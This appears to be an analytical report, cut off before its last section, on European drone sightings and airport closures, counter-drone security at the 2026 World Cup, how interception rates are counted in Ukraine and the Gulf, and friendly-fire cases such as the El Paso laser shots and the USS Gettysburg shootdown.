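The Norwegian police dropped their inquiry into the Oslo incident because they were "unable to confirm or deny" that anyone had seen drones. In early October 2025, sightings stopped flights at Munich several times, and a large police operation did not immediately find anyone responsible. DroneDJ's *Drones, paranoia, and panic* (2025) compares these cases with the shutdown of London's Gatwick Airport just before Christmas 2018, where nobody ever found a drone. In the weeks around the Munich closures, some drones reported across Europe turned out to be stars, planes or balloons.

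The Dutch newspaper Trouw tried to count such cases. Using the platform Dronewatch, its journalists reviewed about 60 reported sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025 and looked for visual, radar or debris evidence. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) gives the results:

| Trouw's finding | Sightings |
|---|---|
| Russian drone, shot down or identified from debris | 4 |
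| Hobby or tourist drone | 3 |
| Something else, such as an aircraft, ship or star | 11 |
| No evidence to confirm a drone | 40 |

The article attributes "at least 14" sightings to aircraft, ships and stars, but that number seems to include the three hobby drones, which Trouw's map shows separately.

Of the 18 sightings that Trouw could classify, seven were drones. The same proportion may not hold for the other 40, because attack drones and airliners are easy to confirm from debris and flight records, while a small drone that flew away is hard to confirm. The journalists also relied on what governments had made public, and military radar tracks might have settled some of the 40.

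Official counts rose more slowly than press reports of disruption. Drone disturbances in Germany rose from 141 in 2024 to 192 in 2025, and illegal drone flights reported by Danish air traffic controllers rose from 92 to 107. Paternoster and Schumann, of Euronews' fact-checking unit, found in a review that publicly reported airport disruptions quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from changes in how airports responded. In December 2024 a sighting at Copenhagen interrupted traffic for ten minutes and caused no cancellations, and nine months later the airport closed for four hours.

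Closures have continued in 2026 and vary widely in length. In September, flights at Reagan National Airport near Washington stopped for about 20 minutes after two pilots reported a drone (Cooper, 2026, *Flights stopped at Washington, DC, area airport as unauthorized drone appears*). Two days later Luxembourg's airport closed for several hours (Meduza, 2026, *Luxembourg's only airport halted flights for hours after 'unauthorized drones' were detected*), and it closed again the following Monday. A suspension at Cologne Bonn lasted about two and a half hours and diverted 15 passenger flights, as well as cargo flights (Airways, *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport*).

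In late 2024, New Jersey residents reported mysterious drones night after night. That December, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the FAA and the Pentagon said in a joint statement that they had received more than 5,000 reports, which had produced about 100 leads. They attributed the sightings to legal commercial, hobby and police drones, and to airplanes, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones. In January 2025, the White House added that the FAA had authorized many of the drones for research and other purposes. Neither explanation included the number of reports in each group. DroneXL (2025), a trade site, relays a comparison with the "ghost rockets" that Swedes reported in 1946, which turned out to be meteors and auroras.

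### The 2026 World Cup and other public events

During the 2026 World Cup, crews watched the sky around American stadiums with radar, radio receivers and cameras. The FAA set up nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions over stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training sites, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026).

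The FBI's total of more than 700 seizures probably includes many drones that nobody stopped in the air. Partway through the tournament, officials reported 1,139 detections, more than 300 drones "mitigated" without force and more than 500 seized, according to DroneDJ. If "mitigated" means stopped in flight, at least about 200 of the seizures probably happened after officers had found the pilot or the landed drone. Officials did not disclose how they had mitigated the 300. At earlier American events, the FBI used technical means against only about 175 of more than 1,400 illegal drones, or about one in eight, according to Autonomy Global's *FIFA's World Cup Will Be America's Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*.

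Most of the pilots appear to have been careless. According to FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* (2026), local police in Dallas could help find drones and pilots but had no authority to seize the drones. Federal agents seized more than 90, often from people who didn't know about the restrictions, and the FBI brought a criminal complaint against at least one person. Kansas City had 48 seizures. Ana Healander, whose company Airspace Link supplied the city's software, told The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) that "genuinely unauthorized, high-risk activity was a small slice of the total". The rest included authorized broadcast drones, police drones and hobbyists who hadn't checked the rules. Her company let 17 agencies see all of these on a shared map. She has an interest in saying the map helped, but her description of the traffic agrees with the FBI's.

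*One day protecting the World Cup* (Murray, 2026), an article on the Coast Guard's own news site, follows one crew at Levi's Stadium in California. When sensors detected the first drone of the day, an operator found its serial number on the FAA's list of approved flights, and the crew went back to watching. At an earlier match, an unapproved drone headed straight for the stadium. The mission commander confirmed its track, checked the list and assessed the threat while a police car drove toward the drone. Within four minutes, officers had found the pilot, who wanted a video of the match. The crew had a drone interceptor ready but did not launch it.

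That was a good outcome, but it shows how much the method depends on pilots being harmless. A quadcopter flying at 15 meters per second covers 3.6 kilometers in four minutes. Officials estimated that they had about 90 seconds to decide, so in a real attack the crew would have had to use the interceptor or stop the drone another way long before anyone found the pilot.

The Department of Transportation's announcement lists no errors or side effects and doesn't give the number of false alarms. But on the morning of one match, Murray's crew discovered a gap in their coverage, caused by a sensor that had been programmed for a different mission. One operator said much of the equipment had arrived at the last minute and that the crew had "a lot of issues" getting it to work. Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a 'forcing function' for drone security* (2026) reports that a 76-day shutdown of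 the Department of Homeland Security had delayed funding, and that some cities installed equipment and trained staff only in the final weeks. The department had warned in May that uncoordinated systems could interfere with each other, according to CSIS.

No major security event happened at the tournament, but this is weak evidence that the defenses would have stopped an attack, since few if any of the drones were attacking. The FBI's count of almost 1,600 detections also leaves out any drone that the sensors missed. The danger of an attack was real. In June, federal prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly explosive drones over a mixed martial arts event at the White House. Most public events have no counter-drone protection. According to CSIS, venues have asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times.

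### Whether better sensors would have settled the cases

McNabb (2026), in *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown*, argues that combining radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones could give airports much more confidence about what is in the air. McNabb edits a drone trade publication whose readers would benefit if airports bought such systems, but the argument is plausible for the first Copenhagen sighting. A system that matched the light to the training plane's track could have identified it within minutes, if the plane was transmitting its position or air traffic control was following it.

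Sensors that keep records would also make the absence of any trace stronger evidence that there was no drone, because they would record real drones more often. Forsvarskommandoen wants detectors that work day and night, measure the distance to an object and document it with radar tracks, pictures or sound. The distance alone would distinguish a nearby drone from a faraway plane.

But more equipment would not have solved every problem. The soldiers at Borris used a flight tracker and still fired at something that nobody has identified. Leipzig's airport may have had drone defense equipment, since Dobrindt said that German airports do, yet an employee found the drone on the ground. Sensors also raise false alarms, as the FAA found at American airports. An airport that closed its runways at every alarm from the hypothetical detector described earlier, with 50 false alarms a day, would hardly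 ever be open. Detecting a drone also does not establish its pilot's intent, and the World Cup crews needed a list of approved flights and a police car to do that.

### The cost of closing and the cost of firing

The Copenhagen closure may have cost roughly €6 million. This assumes that the 20,000 passengers affected there and in Oslo each lost five hours, valued at €30 an hour, for a total of €3 million, and that the airlines lost about the same amount. Losing an airliner with 150 people on board would cost €750 million at €5 million per life, not counting the aircraft. On these illustrative figures, a four-hour closure is worth its cost if staying open would carry more than about a 1 in 125 chance of losing an airliner.

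That is a high risk, because if the sighting has a 44 percent chance of being a drone, a real drone would have to bring down an airliner in about 2 percent of such cases. The risk from an ordinary hobby drone is probably much lower, since Danish controllers reported 107 illegal drone flights in 2025 and only a handful seriously affected traffic. An explosive drone like the one in Leipzig could easily exceed 2 percent. A 20-minute pause costs much less, perhaps €500,000 if the cost is proportional to its length, and is justified at a risk of about 1 in 1,500. Short pauses are therefore easy to justify on weak evidence, but each additional hour needs better evidence that the drone is real or dangerous.

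Shooting at the object would have been harder to justify. With the runways closed, a successful shot mainly saves the cost of the remaining closure, at most €6 million. If there is a 44 percent chance that the object is a drone and a 50 percent chance that the shot stops it, the expected saving is about €1.3 million. The shot would then be justified only if its risk of causing a disaster on the scale of a lost airliner were below about 1 in 570. Police could hardly have been sure the risk was that low beside fuel depots and a full terminal. If their later explanation is right, the larger of the two lights was a plane with at least one person in it. Using a counter-drone system can also cause a closure, as the use of a laser did near El Paso in February 2026.

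A stadium can't clear the area below a drone as an airport can by closing a runway, because nobody can move 68,000 people in 90 seconds, and trying to could cause a crush. A hostile drone therefore remains a serious danger until someone stops it, which is a reason to accept a riskier defeat method than at a closed airport. But debris could fall on the crowd, which is a reason to accept only a gentle method. The Department of Homeland Security responded by buying every American World Cup stadium an interceptor that captures drones, at $1 million each, though even the interceptor could fall on someone. Jason Garrett, who had it ready at Levi's Stadium, told Murray that he mentally mapped every building and grove of trees beforehand and hoped never to use the interceptor.

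## Interception figures from recent wars

Airports and stadiums have faced few confirmed attacks, so their records are poor evidence of how often a defense stops a hostile drone. Wars provide thousands of cases a month. In November 2026, Russia launched 6,421 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine in night-time raids, and Ukrainian forces brought down 5,284, or 82 percent. The newsletter Owl Insight (2026) compiled these totals from the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*. In the Iran war, Iran and allied groups launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones between February 28, 2026, when the war began, and the April 7 ceasefire. Defenders intercepted about 90 percent, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*.

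### How defenders arrive at a rate

An interception rate is the number of drones stopped divided by the number that attacked, and defenders have to estimate both. Ukraine reports the number of drones launched, which its radar operators mostly infer from the tracks they see. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) reported the number detected, so a drone that crashed in the desert undetected would not count as a miss.

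Headquarters counts the drones stopped by adding up the crews' claims, and has to remove duplicates when two crews fired at the same target. Drones stopped by jamming are harder to count, because the only evidence may be a track that disappears from the radar. Jamming may have brought the drone down, but its engine may also have failed, or it may have flown on below radar coverage.

On November 28, 2026, Ukraine reported an attack by 162 drones and said its forces had shot down or suppressed 141 of them, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). "Suppressed" mainly means jammed. The total of 141 combines the two outcomes, and the 162 may include decoys, the cheap drones that Russia sends along to distract the defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that jamming accounts for 30 of the 141 and that 50 of the 162 were unarmed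 decoys:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed drones count as stopped | 141 ÷ 162 | 87% |
| Only drones shot down count as stopped | 111 ÷ 162 | 69% |
| Jammed drones left out entirely | 111 ÷ 132 | 84% |
| Armed drones only, if the defenders stopped every decoy | 91 ÷ 112 | 81% |
| Armed drones only, if the 21 that got through were all decoys | 112 ÷ 112 | 100% |

A government that wanted to look strong could cite the last line, and a critic could cite the second, without either inventing a number. Decoys also distort the official rate, which falls when a crew recognizes a decoy and saves its ammunition, even though that is a good decision.

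Decoys probably had a smaller effect than this in November, when Owl Insight thinks Russia sent few of them. Analysts also disagree on what counts as a decoy. RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* calls the Russian Gerbera a decoy model, while the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists it with the attack drones.

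Drones that get past the defenders don't always hit something. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, counts 671 drones that Ukraine failed to intercept in March 2026 and 515 targets hit. In April it counts 722 unintercepted drones and 595 hits. If each hit involved one drone, 23 percent of March's unintercepted drones and 18 percent of April's struck no recorded target. Some probably crashed or missed, and some may have hit things that nobody reported.

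### Ukraine in late 2026

The overall rate hides a large difference between two kinds of drone. Russia's older Shahed-type drones have propellers, and since the summer of 2026 it has also launched thousands of jet-powered ones. Ukraine intercepted about 55 percent of the 2,730 jets launched in September, President Volodymyr Zelensky said, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. In November, EPIK's *Infrastructure mission kill* (2026) put the rate at around 60 percent for one jet model, the Geran-4, and 85 to 90 percent for the older types. Later figures are better:

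| Period | Jet-powered | Other drones, including decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | not given | Fenbert |
| November, night-time attacks | 73% | 89% | Owl Insight |
| November 22–28 | 77% | 91% | h.ua |
| Statement of December 6 | at least 80% | 95–100% | Fenbert |

The last line gives the figures that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters. His 80 percent for jets is close to the 77 percent his General Staff had reported for a full week. His 95 to 100 percent is harder to reconcile with the week's 91 percent, but he was speaking of regular Shaheds and so may have left out the decoys. He added that the rate depends on the weather.

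The weekly figures for jet drones and other drones may not use the same measure. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine "shot down" 77 percent of the jets but "neutralized" 91 percent of the others, and neutralizing includes jamming. If crews also jammed some jets and the General Staff left those out, the real gap is narrower, though probably still large. By Vivdych's count, 255 jets and only about 70 other drones got through that week.

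A change in the mix of drones can lower the overall interception rate even if the defense has not become worse. Jets made up 44 percent of November's launches. At November's interception rates of 73 percent for jets and 89 percent for other drones, the overall rate would be about 88 percent if jets made up 10 percent of launches, and about 80 percent if they made up 59 percent, the share Russia reached in the last full week of the month. The difference between Ukraine's overall rates in autumn and spring 2026 therefore partly reflects Russia's choice of drones.

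Official counts also disagree with each other. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports 7,143 interceptions for October, made up of 4,455 Shaheds, Gerberas and decoys and 2,688 jets. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a much lower number in its title. Owl Insight's figures imply that Russia launched 5,984 drones that month, so the ministry's total would imply an interception rate of 119 percent.

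The most likely explanation is that Owl Insight counts only night-time attacks, while the ministry also counts daytime ones. The jet figures fit this, since the General Staff counted 1,126 jets in one week of November, 40 percent of Owl Insight's total for the whole month. A week of unusually heavy attacks could also explain part of that. Either way, an interception rate is meaningful only if both of its numbers come from the same count.

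Independent analysts have made only limited improvements to these figures. Owl Insight adds up the Air Force's daily numbers. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), written for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, tracks weekly launches and interceptions and finds that the gap between them began to widen in June. Analysts can use such tallies to catch arithmetic errors and show trends, but not to establish whether a given drone came down. For that, someone outside the military would need wreckage, video or a list of the places hit.

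Ukraine has reasons both to overstate and to understate its interception rate. A high rate reassures civilians and shows allies that their weapons work, while a low one supports requests for more. Crews also have a motive to misreport, since Ukraine has offered units fivefold reward points for downing jet drones, according to a headline that accompanies Fenbert's article. A crew could report a propeller drone as a jet or claim a kill that it shares with another crew. There is no evidence here that crews have done so, but the incentive is a reason to want wreckage or video for each claim.

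Russia's Defense Ministry publishes only the number of drones it says it destroyed. It reported about 15,800 in November and more than 122,000 since the start of the year, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). Nobody can calculate an interception rate from these figures, because Ukraine doesn't publish how many drones it launches. Owl Insight considers the Russian figures heavily manipulated, because social media users keep posting images of targets that Ukrainian drones have hit. Those images prove that some drones get through, but the count of destroyed drones could still be accurate if the attack was very large.

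An unchanged interception rate can also mean more damage if the attacks grow. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the roughly 5,000 Shaheds launched each month hit, or 750 to 1,000 a month. In November 2026, a similar share, 18 percent, got past the defenders, but this amounted to 1,137 drones.

### The Gulf states and Israel

In the first days of the war with Iran, the UAE published unusually detailed figures:

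| Total up to | Detected | Intercepted | Not intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 209 | 195 | 14 | 93% |
| March 3 | 812 | 755 | 57 | 93% |
| March 8 | 1,422 | 1,342 | 80 | 94% |
| March 10 | 1,475 | 1,385 | 90 | 94% |

The first-day figures come from Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, the March 3 figures from Reuters (2026), and the March 8 figures from Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). The last line comes from Hit 96.7, a UAE radio station that reported the Defense Ministry's numbers.

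On March 10 the UAE detected 35 drones and destroyed only 26 of them, or 74 percent. This lower rate could be due to chance, since 35 drones is a small sample, or to a change in Iranian tactics. Either way, one such day barely changes the overall rate across more than 1,400 drones.

Shortly after that day the ministry stopped publishing how many drones it had detected and intercepted, and gave only the number it had "engaged". Breaking Defense quotes two explanations. Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the reason was probably security, since Iran learns from each reported interception that the defenders have one interceptor fewer. Jean-Loup Samaan of the National University of Singapore suspects that Gulf air defenses were running low. The timing would also fit if the ministry wanted to avoid publishing more figures like those of March 10, but that is a guess, and all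 three motives could have played a part.

After that, the figures became easy to misread, because sources used different terms for what is probably the same ministry count. By early April the UAE had engaged 2,038 drones, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad. A few days later, The National's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the country had "intercepted" 2,256, and the Washington Institute gives 2,210 "drone strikes" on the UAE up to April 7. A reader who took one of these figures for interceptions and another for attacks would conclude that the UAE stopped every drone.

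Other Gulf states gave less detail. Qatar had detected 39 drones by March 3 and intercepted 24 of them, or 62 percent. Bahrain reported destroying 91 but did not give the total number of incoming drones. After three weeks of war, some Gulf states claimed interception rates of 80 to 90 percent. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says these rates, "if true", would match the best Ukraine has achieved.

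The record for Israel is thinner. JNS's *US forces shoot down Iranian suicide drones* (2026) cites a Tel Aviv University count of about 760 drones fired at the country, but gives no number for interceptions. The Washington Institute's 90 percent interception rate for the whole war leaves about 440 drones unintercepted, and depending on how many of those were fired at Israel, its rate could have been anything from about 42 to 100 percent. Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran's missiles and drones* (2026) reports that only 17 percent of Iran's missiles and drones went to Israel, so the regional average mostly reflects the Gulf.

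Similar interception rates led to very different damage. Over nearly the same weeks, Russia launched more than 10,000 drones at Ukraine and faced a similar interception rate, according to the Washington Institute, so more than twice as many probably got through there as in the Gulf. But many important targets in the Gulf lie only 100 to 300 kilometers from Iranian launch sites, and Iran moved from striking well-known landmarks to airports, fuel storage and radar sites. Iranian drones and missiles together cut Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports by 17 percent. Ari Cicurel of JINSA, a Washington research institute, argues that high interception rates give an incomplete picture, because Iran set out to dismantle the defenses that made them possible. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Breaking Defense that early strikes had hit warning radars, and that the defenders seemed to be saving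 their interceptor missiles for ballistic missiles.

### What jet-powered drones changed

For most of 2025 and early 2026, Ukraine countered the propeller-driven Shahed with cheap interceptor drones built from racing-drone technology. Ukraine recorded its first Shahed kill by an interceptor drone in May 2025. That September, according to RUSI, interceptors brought down 150 of the 800 drones in a single salvo, or 19 percent, while guns, helicopters and aircraft stopped others. Harasym and colleagues report that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March 2026, and that by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones.

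Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. These drones fly at 320 to 600 kilometers per hour, compared with 185 for the older type, according to EPIK. Tollast, who wrote the RUSI analysis after interviewing air defenders in Ukraine, says cheap interceptor drones "have little hope of catching" them. The Geran-4 also uses altitude to escape, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026).

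Faster drones reduce the area each crew can cover as well as the reaction time calculated earlier. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 kilometers per hour, the crew gets its warning when the attacker is 20 kilometers away, and launching takes a minute. Against a drone flying at 185 kilometers per hour, the interceptor has 329 seconds of flight time and can meet drones that pass up to 27 kilometers to either side. Against one flying at 500, it has 84 seconds and can reach 7 kilometers. Covering a 200-kilometer border would take four crews against the slow drone and fifteen against the fast one. After a miss, the interceptor could also chase the slow drone but not the fast one. The calculation ignores the time needed to climb, so actual coverage would be smaller.

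Ukraine has filled much of the gap with fighter aircraft. Drapatyi said that F-16s bring down 40 percent of all jet drones. If he meant 40 percent of those destroyed, that would be about 50 a day in the last full week of November, which would help explain why he also reported trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles. Countries farther west might not be able to do the same. EPIK calculates that a jet drone launched from near Belarus could reach Vilnius in three to six minutes. NATO allows 15 minutes to get fighters into the air, so only fighters that were already flying could stop such a drone.

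Faster interceptors are the obvious response to faster drones, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. *Fast-flying Shahed drones spur new class of interceptors* (Williams, 2026) describes plans by the manufacturer Powerus for interceptors with rocket or jet engines. Harasym and colleagues wrote in October that Ukrainian firms still had to refine their new models and put them into mass production. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 55 percent in September to 77 percent in late November, which shows that it adapted quickly, but not how much of the improvement came from new interceptor drones and how much from F-16s.

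Ukraine could have started preparing for faster Russian drones earlier. According to RUSI, analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms saw in early 2025 that Russia was about to adopt them, but nobody acted on their warnings. Even an accurate interception rate against one year's drones is a poor guide to the rate against the next year's.

### Harm from debris and stray interceptors

When a defender hits an attack drone, the wreckage still falls, sometimes with the warhead, but official tallies count the interception as a success even if the debris causes harm. The National reported that in April 2026, debris from a successful interception started fires at the Habshan gas complex in Abu Dhabi, causing minor injuries to three people and leading the site to suspend operations. On the first day of the war, debris from interceptions damaged civilian buildings in several parts of the UAE,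 according to the ministry's figures on Hit 96.7.

By early April, Iranian attacks had killed 12 people in the UAE and injured 191, according to Aletihad. Those totals combine casualties from missiles and drones, and from direct hits and debris. Direct hits and debris would often be hard to tell apart even at the scene. After an attack on Kyiv on December 2, a Kyiv Independent photographer found a jet drone's engine beside burnt-out cars in front of the German embassy. The drone could have reached its target or been shot down over the city.

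The share of damage that comes from debris should rise as defenses improve. If 1,000 drones attack and one in 50 intercepted drones falls on something valuable, a defense that stops 90 percent lets 100 drones through and 18 wrecks do damage. A defense that stops 98 percent lets 20 through and about 20 wrecks do damage. The second defense is better, but its own interceptions cause about half of the remaining incidents. Shooting drones down earlier, over open land or water, then helps about as much as intercepting more of them, which is another reason the time lost to faster drones matters.

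Interceptors that miss their targets can also kill people on the ground. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. NATO concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defense missile fired at a Russian barrage, though Ukraine disputed this. The defenders were shooting at missiles rather than drones, but any defense that fires large interceptors near a border or a town poses the same danger. Small interceptor drones and gunfire spread less debris than heavy missiles, so these cheaper weapons may also be safer for people below, although crews fire many more of them.

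### How much the weapons decide

None of this tells us who or what made the decision to fire. The answer depends on the weapon, and for most of them the machine's role is greatest in the last seconds:

| Weapon | Who finds the target | Who approves the engagement | The last seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone flown by video | Radar, then the pilot's camera | The pilot | The pilot steers, or homing software does if the drone has it |
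| Merops interceptor drone | Radar or other sensors | The crew that launches it | The drone can home in on the target by itself |
| Bullfrog gun turret, Marine Corps version | The turret | An operator | The turret aims and fires |
| Gepard, a German tank-like vehicle with two cannons | Its radar | The crew | A computer aims and a gunner fires |
| Phalanx ship gun in automatic mode | Its radar | Nobody, once the crew has switched the mode on | The gun aims, fires and corrects its own aim |
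| F-16 with a homing missile | Ground radar and the pilot | The pilot | The missile steers itself |

Homing software in an interceptor drone does the same job as the guidance system in an air-to-air missile, which has long steered itself after launch. Hardly anyone would call an F-16 a weapon with a human out of the loop, because the pilot picked the target. The risk is that the drone loses its target and locks onto something else nearby, which over a city might be a police helicopter. There may be nothing else to hit in an empty sky.

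In a description that doesn't come from a manufacturer, Tollast writes that tactical radars direct Ukraine's interceptor drones toward their targets, and that the interceptors can hit propeller-driven drones above 3 kilometers except in bad weather. Ukraine had to race to find enough people to fly them, so automation is attractive there for the same reason Dominicus gave for air bases. Needing fewer pilots would help even if the software flew no better than they do.

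Merops is an American interceptor drone that the US Army rushed to NATO partners after drones had strayed into their airspace. It then took only 142 days to become a "program of record", which means it has a regular place in the Army's budget, according to Newdick (2026), *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*. That speed is evidence that the Army wanted the weapon badly, but not of how often the drone hits or how often its crews leave the final approach to the software. The miss rate reported for Bullfrog is also weak evidence, as explained earlier.

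None of the tallies above separates engagements by control mode, so they cannot show whether requiring human approval reduces interceptions. That would take a log of each engagement with the control mode recorded. The sample would be large enough, since detecting a difference between, say, 77 and 82 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 1,000 engagements in each mode, and Ukraine faced 1,126 jet drones in one week. But crews would probably switch to automatic mode when many drones came at once, so the automatic engagements would be harder. A fair comparison would have to match attacks of similar size or assign the mode at random, and commanders are unlikely to randomize it under fire.

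Even a perfect log of this kind would cover only half of the question. Like the detection rate in the earlier calculations, an interception rate is a share of the hostile drones, so it leaves out harmless tracks. If a crew or a machine shoots down every attacker and also a friendly aircraft, the rate is still 100 percent.

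## Cases in which defenders misjudged the target

Public knowledge of shots at harmless or friendly aircraft comes from individual cases, and the quality of the evidence varies widely. The US Navy released a 152-page investigation after one of its cruisers shot down an American fighter in 2024. The public record of two laser shots in Texas in 2026 consists of little more than brief statements and remarks from anonymous officials.

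### Two laser shots in Texas

In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection personnel fired a laser at an object near Fort Bliss, an Army base at El Paso, because they took it for a Mexican cartel's drone. The Army had lent them the weapon, a counter-drone laser called LOCUST, according to Altman (2026), in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use*. Their first guess was reasonable, since officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 meters of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day, according to OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026).

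The defenders probably misidentified the object. A US official told NPR that it now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026), and one of the sources for ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also called it a balloon. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy instead wrote that the government had responded to an incursion by a cartel drone and that "the threat has been neutralized." Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, doubted his account.

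Accounts also conflict on whether the laser hit anything. Sources told Michigan Public and ABC News that CBP had shot the object down, while the Associated Press, in a story carried by OPB, reported that the firing "did not hit a target." Both could be true only if the AP did not count a balloon as a target. The sensor data might settle the question, but according to Duckworth (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, the administration has said the incident is classified.

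Late on February 10, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, for a few hours, and airlines canceled flights. ABC News reported that the laser shot had come days earlier. A drone that CBP had already brought down would not be a reason to close the airspace that night, so Duffy's explanation that a drone prompted the closure works only if there was another one. The laser is a better explanation. According to New York Times reporting that Altman cites, the FAA was still assessing the laser's danger to other aircraft and had warned the Pentagon that it would have to close the airspace if it didn't get enough time and information.

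The FAA and the Pentagon disagree about who was at fault. The FAA said the Pentagon had not provided the data for a safety assessment. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that 14 months of coordination had preceded the event and that the law did not require FAA approval. Duckworth replied that the same law requires both agencies to assess the risk to the airspace before anyone uses the weapon.

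In the earlier formula for when to fire, H, the harm of hitting a harmless object, was close to zero, because nobody loses much when a laser burns a balloon. The losses came from C, the side effects of the shot. Better identification would have prevented this shot, but the FAA would probably have closed the airspace even if the object had been a cartel drone.

On February 26, the military used a laser against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to CBP, the same agency that had fired at the supposed cartel drone two weeks before. The FAA closed more airspace, but this did not affect commercial flights. The Pentagon, the FAA and CBP acknowledged the shot in a joint statement and promised better communication "to prevent such incidents in the future."

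OPB reported that it wasn't clear why the military had fired. The crew had apparently detected a real drone but was wrong about whose it was, a mistake that a shared list of flights could have prevented. Pentagon guidance from December 2025 already allowed bases to share drone tracks with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, but that is much weaker than requiring agencies to announce their own flights.

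In March, a few weeks before the Pentagon and the FAA announced their laser safety agreement, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents together.

### Two warships in the Red Sea

In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea when it fired two missiles at a drone its crew could not identify. The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper, which survived because both missiles failed. Germany's defense ministry said the crew had first checked with allies in the area and that none had recognized the drone as theirs. The check was sensible, but it can prevent such a mistake only if the question reaches whoever is flying the aircraft.

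The record is much fuller for the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which coordinated air defense for the Harry S. Truman aircraft carrier group. On the night of December 21, 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the group with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

The Gettysburg's crew had poor information. Link 16, the network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times (2025). The Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had been failing on and off. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty that night. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar plane overhead was having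 trouble with its radar.

The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed on the carrier, but several Super Hornet fighters were still returning. The crew first tagged two of them as "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles.

A faulty IFF system is especially dangerous when nobody knows about the fault. Suppose a track is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and a working system gets an answer from 99 percent of friendly aircraft. If no answer comes, the track is 99 percent likely to be hostile. If a faulty system gets an answer from only half of friendly aircraft, a track that doesn't answer is only 67 percent likely to be hostile. A crew that trusts the system will still believe the likelihood is 99 percent.

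The investigators attributed the decision to fire to the captain, Justin Hodges. The ship's combat system, Aegis, automates much of the sensor processing and weapons control, but a person chose to fire. The ship launched its first missile at 11:25 p.m. Universal Time. The two airmen in one returning jet assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon until it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it struck. A second missile, launched about a minute later, passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

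At strike group headquarters, a military lawyer was the first to notice the mistake. The crew had reported a cruise missile, but the lawyer saw blue tracks, which mark friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both launches came within about a minute, so an order after the first report would have had to be almost immediate to prevent the second launch.

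The investigators concluded that Hodges had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him recover, and that the decision was "neither responsible nor prudent." The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the Navy blamed this and three other accidents on poor training and poor performance by crews and commanders. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up) on the Gettysburg, and poor cohesion in the group. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

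The equipment was partly to blame. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault existed across the fleet and that they had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting problems in Aegis, according to The War Zone. Another captain with the same equipment would have started with the same false picture, but might have done better, since the investigators thought Hodges had enough information to hold fire.

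### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

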